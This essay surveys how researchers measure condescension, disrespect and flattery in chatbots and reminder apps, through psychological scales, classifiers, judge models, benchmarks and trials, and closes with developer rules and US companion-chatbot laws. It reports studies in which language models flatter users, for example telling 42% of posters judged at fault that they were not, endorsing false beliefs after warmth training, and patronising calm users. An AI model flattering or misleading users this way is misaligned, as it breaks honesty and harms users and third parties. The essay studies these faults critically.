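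Other scales measure the effect on the person. Beiwen Chen and colleagues' 2015 scale measures how far the three basic psychological needs are satisfied or frustrated. Todd Heatherton and Janet Polivy's 1991 scale measures state self-esteem, or how people see themselves at the moment. Many psychologists measure mood with a list of twenty words, such as "ashamed" and "proud", and ask people to rate how strongly they feel each one. William Cupach and Christine Carson's 2002 scale of face threat grew out of research on complaints between people who know each other.

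| Instrument | Sample item or observation | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal justice | "Has he/she treated you with dignity?" | The person's verdict on the treatment |
| Need frustration | "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" | Damage to a basic psychological need |
| State self-esteem | "I feel as smart as others" | A change in how people see themselves |
| Mood | How "ashamed" or "upset" someone feels now | The immediate sting |
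| Face threat | How rude a remark was, or how far it limited one's choices | Loss of approval or of freedom to act |
| Diary | A note written soon after a message arrives | The occasion, before memory changes it |
| Behaviour | Muting an app or deleting it | A reaction that needs no questionnaire |

People can react to the same chatbot in ways that involve different sides of face. In *Polite But Boring?*, where a chatbot challenged people's choices, one participant felt "like I was being shamed", while another complained that it was not doing as asked. A single rating of respect would hide this difference, which affects the remedy. The first person might want a gentler tone, while the second might want the chatbot to stop questioning decisions.

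The scales also suit different lengths of time. People's answers about need frustration usually describe their lives in general, so one tactless reminder would hardly change them, but a year of reminders might. Mood and state self-esteem can shift within minutes, so they are better for experiments such as Wenzel et al.'s on voice assistant errors.

Diaries, like those in the study of phone notifications, record reactions that people would forget by the end of the week. But writing down every irritating message could make people more irritable, or encourage the brooding that Simpson warned about. Researchers can check for this by giving some participants a diary and others only a questionnaire at the end.

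Behaviour is easy to record, but its meaning is often unclear. Someone who mutes a language app may feel insulted, or may have finished the trip they were studying for. Someone else might keep using an automatic pill dispenser that she finds humiliating because she needs her tablets. If a company randomly assigns two wordings of a reminder and more people mute one of them, the wording is the likely cause, but the company would still have to ask people why they muted it.

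### Chien and Danks's measurement plan

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) reviewed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all of them refer to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language about a group. They argue that this focus is too narrow and that the term should also cover changes in a person's thoughts and feelings. For example, if an algorithm labels a loan applicant a credit risk but approves the loan anyway, the label may still lower the applicant's opinion of themselves.

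Their plan has roughly four steps:

1. Psychologists and people from the affected communities work out which harms a particular system is likely to cause.
2. Researchers decide whether to look for effects on individuals, on groups or on both, because an effect too small to matter for one person can add up across a group.
3. They choose scales that psychologists have already validated, and adjust them for the culture and the period.
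4. They measure people before and after they use the system, and follow them up.

In a case study by Chien and Danks, a user asks ChatGPT to name some famous soccer stars, and the examples it gives are all men. Chien and Danks ask whether a woman or a non-binary person who plays soccer would then be less inclined to pursue it. They suggest measuring this with a four-item scale of perceived competence, a 23-item scale of feelings of inadequacy and a 50-question personality inventory. The competence scale seems the most promising. Personality changes slowly, so an inventory would probably miss the effect of one conversation.

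The case study lists possible harms without measuring any, and Chien and Danks identify several obstacles to doing so. A survey after every conversation would annoy users and attract a biased set of answers. Asking the right questions beforehand requires knowing what the conversation will be about. Tracing an effect to one conversation could take years of follow-up. They therefore expect companies will often have to rely on passive measures, such as changes in users' behavior, as indirect signs of how users feel.

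The plan is about how systems portray groups, but it applies equally well to how a system treats its user. For example, researchers could measure a smartwatch wearer's sense of competence before and after a month of messages about her step count.

### Software that detects condescension

Software can label far more text than people can. Wang and Potts (2019) built the *TalkDown* dataset from Reddit by searching for replies that quoted part of a comment and complained that it was condescending. Crowd workers labelled nearly 5,000 of these exchanges and judged 65% of them condescending.

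Wang and Potts then trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to recognise the condescending passages. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over condescending and ordinary passages, the best model scored 0.650 when it had only the quoted passage and 0.684 when it also had the text before it. A model that never flagged anything would have scored 0.488. The added context helped only a little, perhaps because it was just the earlier part of the same comment. The model had no information about who the two people were or how they had interacted before. The collection also leaves out anyone who felt patronised but didn't complain.

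Annotators for *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) labelled 10,637 paragraphs from news stories about groups such as refugees, homeless people and disabled people, and found condescension in 995. Some of their categories would suit chatbots, including "shallow solution", where a writer offers an easy answer to a deep problem, and "authority voice", where a writer advises people about their own situation. But the paragraphs were written about vulnerable people for a general audience, so a detector trained on them might recognise pity for homeless people but miss condescension addressed directly to a user, such as "Take a deep breath".

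The two main annotators gave the same label to 86% of the paragraphs, which sounds better than it is. Most paragraphs contained no condescension, so two people who rarely flagged anything would agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.41, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 77% of the paragraphs by chance. Kappa rose to 0.61 when Pérez-Almendros and colleagues left out paragraphs that either annotator considered borderline. Borderline cases are probably common in covert harm, so 0.41 is the more realistic guide.

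### Why most of a detector's flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when condescension is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of condescending replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and that 1% of a chatbot's replies are condescending. Out of 10,000 replies:

| | Condescending | Not condescending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
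| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. The detector could still save a lot of work, because a reviewer who read the 585 flagged replies would find 90 of the 100 condescending ones. But if a company used the share of flagged replies as its rate of condescension, it would report nearly 6%, about six times the true rate.

A simple formula corrects the estimate:

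true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%, but the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the company believed that rate was 4% instead of 5%, it would estimate that 2.2% of replies were condescending, more than double the true rate.

Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, trained a small BERT model to detect condescension in news paragraphs. Its precision was 0.565 and its recall 0.495, so it caught about 52 of the 105 condescending paragraphs in the test set and wrongly flagged about 40 of the other 941. About one paragraph in ten was condescending. If only one in a hundred had been, a model with the same error rates would have been right in only about a tenth of its flags.

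Much more capable models exist, but if condescension is rare, they too must almost never flag ordinary replies by mistake. If 1% of replies were condescending, a detector that caught 90% of them could wrongly flag only about one ordinary reply in a thousand for nine out of ten of its flags to be right. Nobody knows the true rate for chatbots. Wang and Potts had to guess it even for Reddit, and assumed one condescending comment for every twenty others.

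### Language models as judges

Researchers now often describe a fault to a large language model and have it score replies, instead of training a special detector. The scores depend heavily on the description. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) has a model rate impoliteness from 0 to 100, using a prompt that lists curt or overly direct language and a lack of pleasantries as signs of it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines an impolite assistant by its "unnecessarily demeaning or inconsiderate stance" and excludes mere brevity or directness. The message "7,300 steps today" might count as impolite under the first definition but not the second. Most people in the notification survey wanted a neutral, direct manner, so the second definition is closer to what they meant by respect.

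Researchers can also use a judge model to look for unequal treatment that no single user would notice. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave two speech-based models the same requests in synthetic voices that differed in accent, gender and emotion. A judge model then classified the tone of the replies, using labels such as patronising, dismissive and moralising. This design could catch a case like the bank whose telephone assistant simplified its answers for some accents, but researchers would need to check the labels against human listeners' judgements.

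Recent benchmarks mostly measure disrespect as part of something broader, or measure something close to it:

- *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow written rules of behaviour. One rule forbids condescending, patronising, dismissive or judgmental language, and tells the assistant to help "without over-explaining or diagnosing". That describes the boiler reply well.
- Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, put 60 models through scripted conversations in which a user keeps pushing, for instance by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. Coders recorded whether each model gave in and how it behaved, such as by warning the user or naming the user's feelings. Newer models gave in less often, while several aspects of manner depended on which company had made the model.
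- Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models on 809 measures of psychological, physical and social wellbeing, using simulated users in six-turn conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%.
- Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested 26 models for flattery, claims to have feelings and other kinds of excessive warmth. The best model broke 13.8% of the requirements that applied. None of the requirements concerns rudeness, so a model could pass every one of them and still be contemptuous.

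*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) validated eight questionnaire items with human judges, then had three language models apply them to 838 conversations. Researchers could develop a scale of disrespect in the same way, starting with what users themselves consider disrespectful.

### CURATe and the limits of memory

*CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an assistant takes account of what a user has already told it. In an early trial, the researchers told four chatbots that their father had died the day before, and all four responded with sympathy. After two unrelated questions, the researchers asked what to do for Father's Day. Three of the four chatbots suggested presents or outings for "your dad" without mentioning the death.

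The finished benchmark works as follows:

1. The user mentions a severe allergy, a severe phobia, a physical limitation or a past trauma, together with three unimportant facts.
2. The user asks three trivia questions. In most versions, the user also mentions what one or more other people enjoy.
3. The user asks about an activity that would be dangerous or distressing because of the first fact.
4. A judge model marks the reply as a pass, a fail or unclear. To pass, the reply must acknowledge the fact and respond to it appropriately.

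Ten models answered five versions of each of 337 cases. On average, they passed 75.1% of cases when no other people were involved, but only 43.2% when three others were keen on the activity. In a smaller test, six models passed an average of 51.5% of cases when prompted to be helpful and harmless, and 94.6% when prompted to consider the user's personal risks and sensitivities. The models had all the information they needed with both prompts, which supports the complaint that "helpful and harmless" is too general a standard.

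Those models are long out of date, so the method is more interesting than the scores. One weakness is that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, was also one of the ten models and got the highest score. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them (kappas of 0.92 and 1.00), but they left out the replies it had labelled unclear, where disagreement was most likely.

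An assistant could pass every case and still be tactless, because the judge scores whether a reply takes the fact into account, not its tone. A reply such as "With your phobia, obviously not" might pass. Remembering can also cause offence. The sleep coach's "You've asked this before" depends on memory, and an assistant that mentions a bereavement in every conversation would be cruel in a different way from one that forgets it.

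Tact sometimes means remembering something and not mentioning it, so a considerate assistant might never bring up Father's Day with a grieving user. CURATe couldn't reward that silence, because the user always raises the subject and a pass requires an explicit acknowledgement. That requirement makes sense for a peanut allergy, where silence could be dangerous. Alberts writes in the thesis that too much honesty can seem rude and too much helpfulness patronising, so no single kind of behaviour is always right.

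### Agreement between raters

People and models agree more when the question is concrete. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The studies used different materials and statistics, so small differences mean little.

| Study | What raters judged | Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Almendros and colleagues | Condescension in news stories | Two people | 0.41 |
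| Parikh | A model's manner under pressure | Three people | 0.46 |
| Wang and Potts | Condescension on Reddit | Crowd workers | 0.59 |
| Parikh | A model's manner under pressure | Six models | 0.66 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Good and bad effects on wellbeing | Experts and a judge model | 0.67 |
| Huang and colleagues | Flattery and excessive warmth | People and a judge model | 0.71 |
| Parikh | Whether a model gave in | One person and each of six models | 0.84 to 0.91 |

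The models in Parikh's study agreed with one another about manner more than the people did. But consistent raters can still be wrong, particularly if they learned from similar text. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) concludes that tact is a well-defined idea because three language models gave similar scores for the tact of emails. Those scores show that the models rate tact similarly, but not that the emails' recipients would agree with them.

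Models' ratings of subjective qualities sometimes match people's ratings poorly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge model's scores for people's work with AI correlated with human scores at only 0.30 on average, and at 0.17 for a written outreach task.

### What the scores can miss

Raters who lack the context will miss covert harm. For example, a rater who read "you've achieved 73% of your step goal" in a log would not guess that the user had just climbed a mountain. Experts can notice some things that other raters overlook. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), mental health professionals warned that a client might take a phrase as mild as "classic example" as an insult. But even a therapist can only predict that reaction until the client confirms it.

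Raters' own backgrounds also affect their judgements. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. Replacing people with models doesn't remove the problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same sentences in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. All 19 rated the second version as angrier. A judge model with this bias might label a Black user as having started a quarrel when she had only asked a question.

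Standards of politeness differ between cultures as well. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tests models on taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, in which a host may offer food several times because guests first refuse out of good manners. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a standard measure rated 84.5% of a model's replies as polite, but only 41.7% were right for the culture. A benchmark based on English "please" and "thank you" would have missed most of these mistakes. Too much adaptation can also offend people. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), a Singaporean found a reply in "super exaggerated Singlish" slightly cringeworthy, and a Nigerian felt a bit stereotyped.

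Asking users directly avoids some of these errors but introduces others. People who blame themselves for a machine's mistakes, as many did in Liang and Wassink's survey, may rate it as highly respectful even as their self-esteem falls. Researchers who asked only about the assistant would count them as satisfied. Others have been treated badly so often that they no longer expect better, and a mediocre assistant may seem respectful by comparison. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that people's ratings of AI systems reflected their expectations more than the systems' performance. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they expect, and measure self-esteem separately from opinions of the system.

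Thumbs-up ratings are a poor measure of respect because flattery also earns them. Huang and colleagues note that praise and claims of special understanding reliably attract positive feedback. A company that measured respect by approval would therefore train its chatbot to flatter. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how participants saw a flattering chatbot without reducing its effect on them, so changing people's opinion of a chatbot may not protect them from it.

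Tests for flattery can wrongly penalise courtesy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) point out that acknowledging someone's view is a sign of good conversation across a disagreement, but that many tests count it as deference. In their experiment, people preferred more receptive replies to others with equivalent substance. A good test of respect would also keep the substance the same. Otherwise a chatbot could improve its score by withholding criticism, which models already tend to do. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models often didn't tell a person that their behaviour was wrong, even when they had judged it wrong in an independent assessment.

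Cumulative harm is the hardest to measure, because benchmarks usually cover only a few minutes of conversation and the people who are hurt most may leave before a long study ends. Suppose 100 people rate an app's respectfulness at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and the ten unhappiest, who gave it 2.0, then delete it. A company that surveyed only its current users would see the average rise to 4.2, although the app had not changed.

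### What a sound study would combine

A study could test whether a chatbot's manner hurts people by randomly assigning volunteers to one of two versions that give the same help in different tones, then following them for several months. Volunteers would first complete a questionnaire on self-esteem, need frustration and their expectations of the chatbot. During the study, they would report their mood and any offence soon after a random selection of conversations, so that the results include ordinary exchanges as well as memorable ones. They would repeat the questionnaire at the end of the study and a few months later, and the researchers would ask anyone who stopped using the chatbot why.

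With the volunteers' permission, raters would read a sample of the same conversations, including the earlier exchanges. Some raters would share the user's background, and none would know which version had produced the reply. Comparing their labels with the user's report would show which harms outsiders can see. It would also reveal treatment that raters thought disrespectful but the user had not noticed or had come to accept.

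To estimate how common the problem is, researchers need a random sample from normal use, because volunteers may behave differently. If raters found 10 condescending replies among 1,000, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A detector could extend the count to millions of replies if researchers first measured its errors on replies from the same chatbot, separately for each dialect and language.

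## How should these harms be weighed against the benefits?

Preventing these harms involves a trade-off only when the hurtful version of a reminder or chatbot does more good than a considerate one. Sometimes a company can prevent the hurt without giving anything up. For example, "7,300 steps today" is as informative to a climber as "you've achieved 73% of your step goal", and a bank can greet customers by the names they prefer and still run their accounts. When there is a trade-off, a company can't decide how much to give up just from how often people are hurt. Reminders are the best place to look for such trade-offs, because researchers have tested them in large trials.

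### Does a pushy reminder work better?

Text messages help people take their medicine, at least for a while. Jay Thakkar and colleagues (2016) combined 16 randomised trials involving 2,742 people with chronic diseases. The results imply that if half of patients would take their medicine properly without messages, about 68% would with them. But many of the trials relied on patients' own reports, and the median trial lasted only 12 weeks. Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues (2017) also found no improvement when they sent simple reminder devices, such as a bottle cap with a timer, to tens of thousands of people.

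Few trials compare a polite reminder with a rude one, but one in Kenya tested how often reminders were sent and how they were worded. Cristian Pop-Eleches and colleagues (2011) followed 431 people who had recently started HIV treatment. For 48 weeks, some received daily texts, some weekly texts and some none. Among those who got weekly texts, 53% took at least 90% of their doses, compared with 40% of those who got none. Daily texts did no better than none, perhaps because people stopped noticing them. Adding words of encouragement made no difference.

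In the other Kenyan trial, by Richard Lester and colleagues (2010), 538 patients at three clinics got either no texts or a weekly "Mambo?" (Swahili for "How are you?"). Patients replied that they were fine or had a problem, and a health worker phoned anyone who reported a problem or didn't answer. In the group that received the texts, 62% said they had taken nearly all their medicine, compared with 50% in the other group, and more of them had the virus under control. The phone calls may explain much of the benefit. Still, the texts worked without mentioning tablets, and they gave patients a chance to say how they were.

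In the largest test of wording, Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) sent 19 kinds of text about flu vaccination to patients with an upcoming doctor's appointment. The study included 47,306 people, and on average the texts raised vaccination by about 5% in relative terms. Texts that sounded like ordinary messages from a doctor's office did better than surprising, casual or chatty ones. The most successful text told patients twice that a flu shot was reserved for them. This fits the notification survey, in which people wanted machines to speak in a way that suited their role. But none of these trials tested guilt or scolding, so they don't show that pressure fails.

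Self-determination theory, the source of the three basic psychological needs, predicts that pressure will work at first and then wear off. Alberts explains the prediction in her thesis by separating four kinds of outside motivation:

- External regulation: a person acts to get a reward or satisfy a demand.
- Introjection: she acts to avoid guilt or to feel proud.
- Identification: she accepts that the result matters to her.
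- Integration: she has fitted the behaviour into her other goals and values.

The pill dispenser's "You forgot again" relies on introjection. The theory implies that the message will work only as long as the dispenser keeps repeating it, whereas an owner who understands what the tablets do may keep taking them without being scolded.

Alberts found 15 computing papers that applied the theory to technologies for changing behaviour. All of them gave lasting motivation as a possible benefit, but few could show it. Only nine tested a new design with users. Four of those tests lasted a single session, and the other five ranged from six sessions to two years. The median sample across the studies was 35 people. Most of the papers also aimed to keep people using the app, and only one explicitly set out to help people continue the behaviour without it.

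The papers contained 50 design suggestions, some relevant to tone. One was to let people set their own reminders, so that each prompt comes from a decision they made. Another was to show users how their peers were doing, but this backfired when researchers tried it, and they proposed team competitions instead.

Evidence from outside computing is stronger. Alberts cites a meta-analysis by Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues in which health behaviour improved along with people's sense of acting by choice, both at the end of a programme and at a later follow-up. This is a correlation, and success may lead people to feel that they chose the effort. But the finding gives designers no reason to expect that making people feel guilty will produce lasting improvement.

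Pressure can also drive people away. Mette Damgaard and Christina Gravert (2018) found that a charity's email reminders increased donations but also made more people unsubscribe. Counting only the donations would overstate the reminders' net benefit.

### A reminder that people switch off

An invented example shows how much this harm can matter. Suppose people take 70% of their doses without a reminder. A neutral reminder raises this to 80%, and nobody switches it off. An insistent one raises it to 84% among people who keep it on, but some switch it off and go back to 70%.

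If *s* is the share of people who switch off the insistent reminder, its average benefit is 14(1 − *s*) points. It loses its advantage when

14(1 − s) = 10, so s = 1 − 10/14 ≈ 0.29

If 20% of people switch off the insistent reminder, its average gain is 11.2 points, and it is still better than the neutral one. If 40% switch it off, the average gain is 8.4 points and the neutral reminder is better. A trial that measured only the people who kept the insistent reminder on would report a gain of 14 points in both cases.

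The calculation so far leaves out the annoyance of being nagged. Let *n* be the harm of one insistent message, as a fraction of the good that one extra dose does. A hundred messages bring 14 extra doses and cause 100*n* of annoyance, so the average benefit becomes (1 − *s*)(14 − 100*n*).

| Harm of one insistent message | Share switching off at which the neutral reminder catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
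| 1/1,000 of a dose | 28% |
| 1/100 of a dose | 23% |
| 1/50 of a dose | 17% |
| 1/25 of a dose | 0% |

If a vitamin tablet does little good, one unpleasant message might easily be as bad as missing a twenty-fifth of a dose, and the insistent reminder would have no advantage even if everybody kept it on. Missing a dose of a drug that prevents seizures could put someone in hospital, so the annoyance hardly matters and the threshold returns to about 29%.

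The threshold is no higher when missed doses are dangerous, because the people who switch the reminder off miss dangerous doses too. It can even be lower, because the insistent reminder concentrates the risk in the people who switch it off. Suppose the harm comes from missing two days in a row, and missing one day doesn't affect the chance of missing the next. The chance of missing any two consecutive days is 4% with the neutral reminder, 2.6% with the insistent one and 9% with none. The insistent reminder then loses its advantage when 22% of people switch it off. If the harm comes from missing three days in a row, the figure falls to 17%.

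In reality, missed days tend to cluster, and people who switch a reminder off differ from those who keep it. A manufacturer would have to find out who switches it off. The insistent version is worse than the example suggests if it loses the most forgetful users, but losing people who never needed reminding does little harm.

It should also find out what causes the extra four points. An insistent reminder may work because of its repetition rather than its scolding tone. "Your 8 p.m. tablet is still in the dispenser" could appear three times without blaming anyone. When a missed dose is dangerous, the dispenser could also phone a relative the owner chose in advance, which would probably protect her better than a sharper tone.

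### Sums, limits and choices

The example adds up harms and benefits. The main advantage of this method is that it counts people who never write in. Without it, a company might withdraw a reminder after 50 complaints, not noticing that the reminder had been preventing 500 missed doses a week. The method would also expose a reminder that most people had switched off, even if the few who kept it gave it good reviews.

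Adding up harms and benefits works badly when a system gets its results by humiliating people. Imagine a care home that announces missed tablets over a loudspeaker, using residents' names. Sixty residents take their medicine more reliably because they dread the announcement, and one or two are shamed each week. The sum might favour the loudspeaker. A defender of this approach can reply that a proper sum would include the dread and shame. But then the verdict depends on how many extra tablets taken would outweigh the dread, and most people would object to the loudspeaker before calculating that.

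The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraint" for a rule that limits how we may treat people, however much good breaking it would do. Respect could be such a limit. Alberts leans toward this view in the thesis, which asks designers to judge the means a system uses as well as its results. A limit would rule out the loudspeaker and apps that display fake sadness without weighing their benefits. It would also protect people whose harm is never recorded, such as the bank customer who doesn't know that the system gave her a simpler answer because of her accent.

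Emergencies are hard for this view. Under Alberts's list of duties, a system should wait until someone asks for extra help and be polite by default. But a dispenser that detects its owner reaching for a second dose of a heart drug should interrupt her immediately, loudly and in front of her guests if necessary. A defender could say that such an interruption isn't disrespectful, because any sensible person would want it. That seems right for an overdose but is less clear for a skipped walk or a late bedtime, and an app's developer could claim that its users would be grateful for almost anything. Some philosophers therefore accept that a limit can be overridden when enough is at stake, but then someone has to decide how much is enough, which again requires weighing harms against benefits.

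Letting each user choose the tone avoids much of this. Some Duolingo users love the owl's threats and others hate them, so no single tone would suit everyone. Offering a choice is also respectful in itself, because it treats people as competent to say how they want to be addressed. Alberts and colleagues note that designers adopted an excitable, first-name friendliness partly because studies found that it engaged people more in general. A setting would let users who dislike that style turn it off.

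A person can want different things at different times. A man might ask an app to criticize his drinking mercilessly, then tell it three weeks later to leave him alone. It isn't obvious which request the app should obey, or whether it should have asked him at the start what to do if he changed his mind. Many people never open the settings, so they get the company's default. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to choose, and the owner of a smart speaker can't choose for everyone who overhears it.

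These methods can work in sequence. Limits can exclude shaming and deception, users can choose among the remaining styles, and a tally of benefits and harms can set the default for those who don't choose. Emergency exceptions would be narrow, and users would know about them beforehand. Borderline cases would remain, such as whether to respect the drinker's choice of a merciless app or exclude it as shaming. A more serious weakness is that chatbot users often choose to hear that they are right.

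### When avoiding offence becomes flattery

A chatbot that never risked offending anyone would have to praise weak essays, accept bad plans and be vague about unwelcome test results. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this failing as too much protection of the user's face. A chatbot can protect someone's wish for approval by calling their behaviour admirable when it isn't, and their wish to be left free by declining to correct them. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, makes the same distinction and notes that respecting a user's autonomy can lead a model to leave a plain mistake uncorrected.

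Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared their answers with human-written ones. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and three human annotators checked a sample of its labels. The table shows how often each kind of behaviour appeared.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedged or indirect wording | 87% | 20% |
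| Suggesting only coping or reflection, not a real change | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One user had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park because there were no bins. The top reply blamed the user, but GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". Across the models, 42% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong were told that they weren't.

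The comparison with people shows how unusual the models' manner is, but not how much of it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human answers as correct, and strangers giving advice can be needlessly blunt. Hedged wording is often just courtesy, and Isley and colleagues found that other tests of flattery also counted courtesy as flattery. Tests of sycophancy also disagree. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on a test of agreement with users' factual claims, but as the least sycophantic on Cheng and colleagues' test.

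One example Cheng and colleagues give of advice that avoids real change is telling someone to breathe when they should leave a toxic relationship. "Take a deep breath" was also the condescending part of the reply to the woman with the broken boiler. The same words can therefore be sycophantic in one conversation and condescending in another, and in both cases the chatbot soothes the user instead of dealing with the problem. A model that learned to answer the question might become both less sycophantic and less condescending, despite the supposed trade-off between the two.

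### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where a Reddit forum had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

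| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. A chatbot's tact may therefore harm somebody outside the conversation, such as a sister who never gets an apology, and the usual measures of user satisfaction would not include her.

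The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. They measured intentions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how many of the intended apologies took place.

The result on tone is the most useful for designers. Whether the reply endorsed people's behaviour affected how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, humanlike style had no significant effect on either. A chatbot could therefore kindly tell someone that he owes his sister an apology without making the advice less effective.

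It is hard to make a model warmer without changing the substance of its answers. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five language models to sound more empathetic, then tested them on facts, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they were especially likely to endorse a false belief when the user seemed sad. Training models to be colder did not have this effect. Gentle wording does little harm by itself, but training a model to be gentle can also make it more likely to agree with users who are wrong. A company that changes its chatbot's tone should check its accuracy afterwards, particularly with unhappy users.

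Criticism from people can be frank without being insulting. David Yeager and colleagues (2014) had teachers return essays with critical comments to 44 seventh-graders. Some students also got a note saying that the teacher had high standards and believed the student could meet them. Among Black students, 72% of those who got this note revised their essays, compared with 17% of those who got a neutral one. The groups were very small, and a chatbot's confidence in a student may mean less than a teacher's. But without softening the criticism, the note told students why they were getting it, which removed one insulting explanation.

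Companies have little commercial reason to find this balance. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest". A company can still decide that flattery has gone too far, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within days. But that update was so flattering that users mocked it publicly, and milder flattery doesn't attract such protest.

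### What developers tell their models

The largest developers have written rules about candour and tone. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, told models not to sound condescending or patronising and not to make unsolicited personal comments. They also prohibited sycophancy. When someone asks for criticism, the model should be a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. Most of the style rules are defaults that users and companies building on the model can change.

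Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked as a form of excessive caution, along with needless caveats, refusals based on unlikely harms and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. It also says Claude should not tell even white lies, which ordinary manners allow. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and how to put it compassionately.

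Both documents take an approach similar to the sequence of limits, choices and sums, treating honesty almost as a limit and tone as something users can adjust. If a user asks whether her novel is ready to send to agents and the opening chapters are dull, the model could not call the book brilliant under either document, but it could begin its feedback with the chapters that work.

Bad news that the user didn't ask for is harder to judge. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to correct the commas in his business plan, and the plan assumes that he can sell alcohol without a licence. Alberts's duty to wait until asked before giving extra help suggests that the chatbot should correct the commas and stop. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should share relevant information by default, but other considerations can outweigh this. Here the possible loss is large and the offence would be slight, so the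 chatbot should correct the commas first and then mention the licence once. If the only problem were a dull company name, the chatbot could reasonably say nothing about it.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI already had a rule against condescension when GPT-5.2 Instant began telling calm users to breathe. The rules are more useful as a public standard, because users and researchers can say which rule a reply broke.

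### Laws that require reminders

Legislators have chosen a trade-off of their own by requiring chatbots to interrupt people. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. The law took effect in January 2026 and has separate rules for two situations:

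1. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the company must state clearly that it is not.
2. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. In a continuing conversation, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

Someone injured because a company broke these rules can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft was stricter and required a notice at the start of every conversation and every three hours afterwards, whatever the user's age.

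Other states have set different limits. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the following rules as of mid-2026, though some had not yet taken effect. Oregon's and Washington's laws, for example, start in January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

| Required reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
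| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
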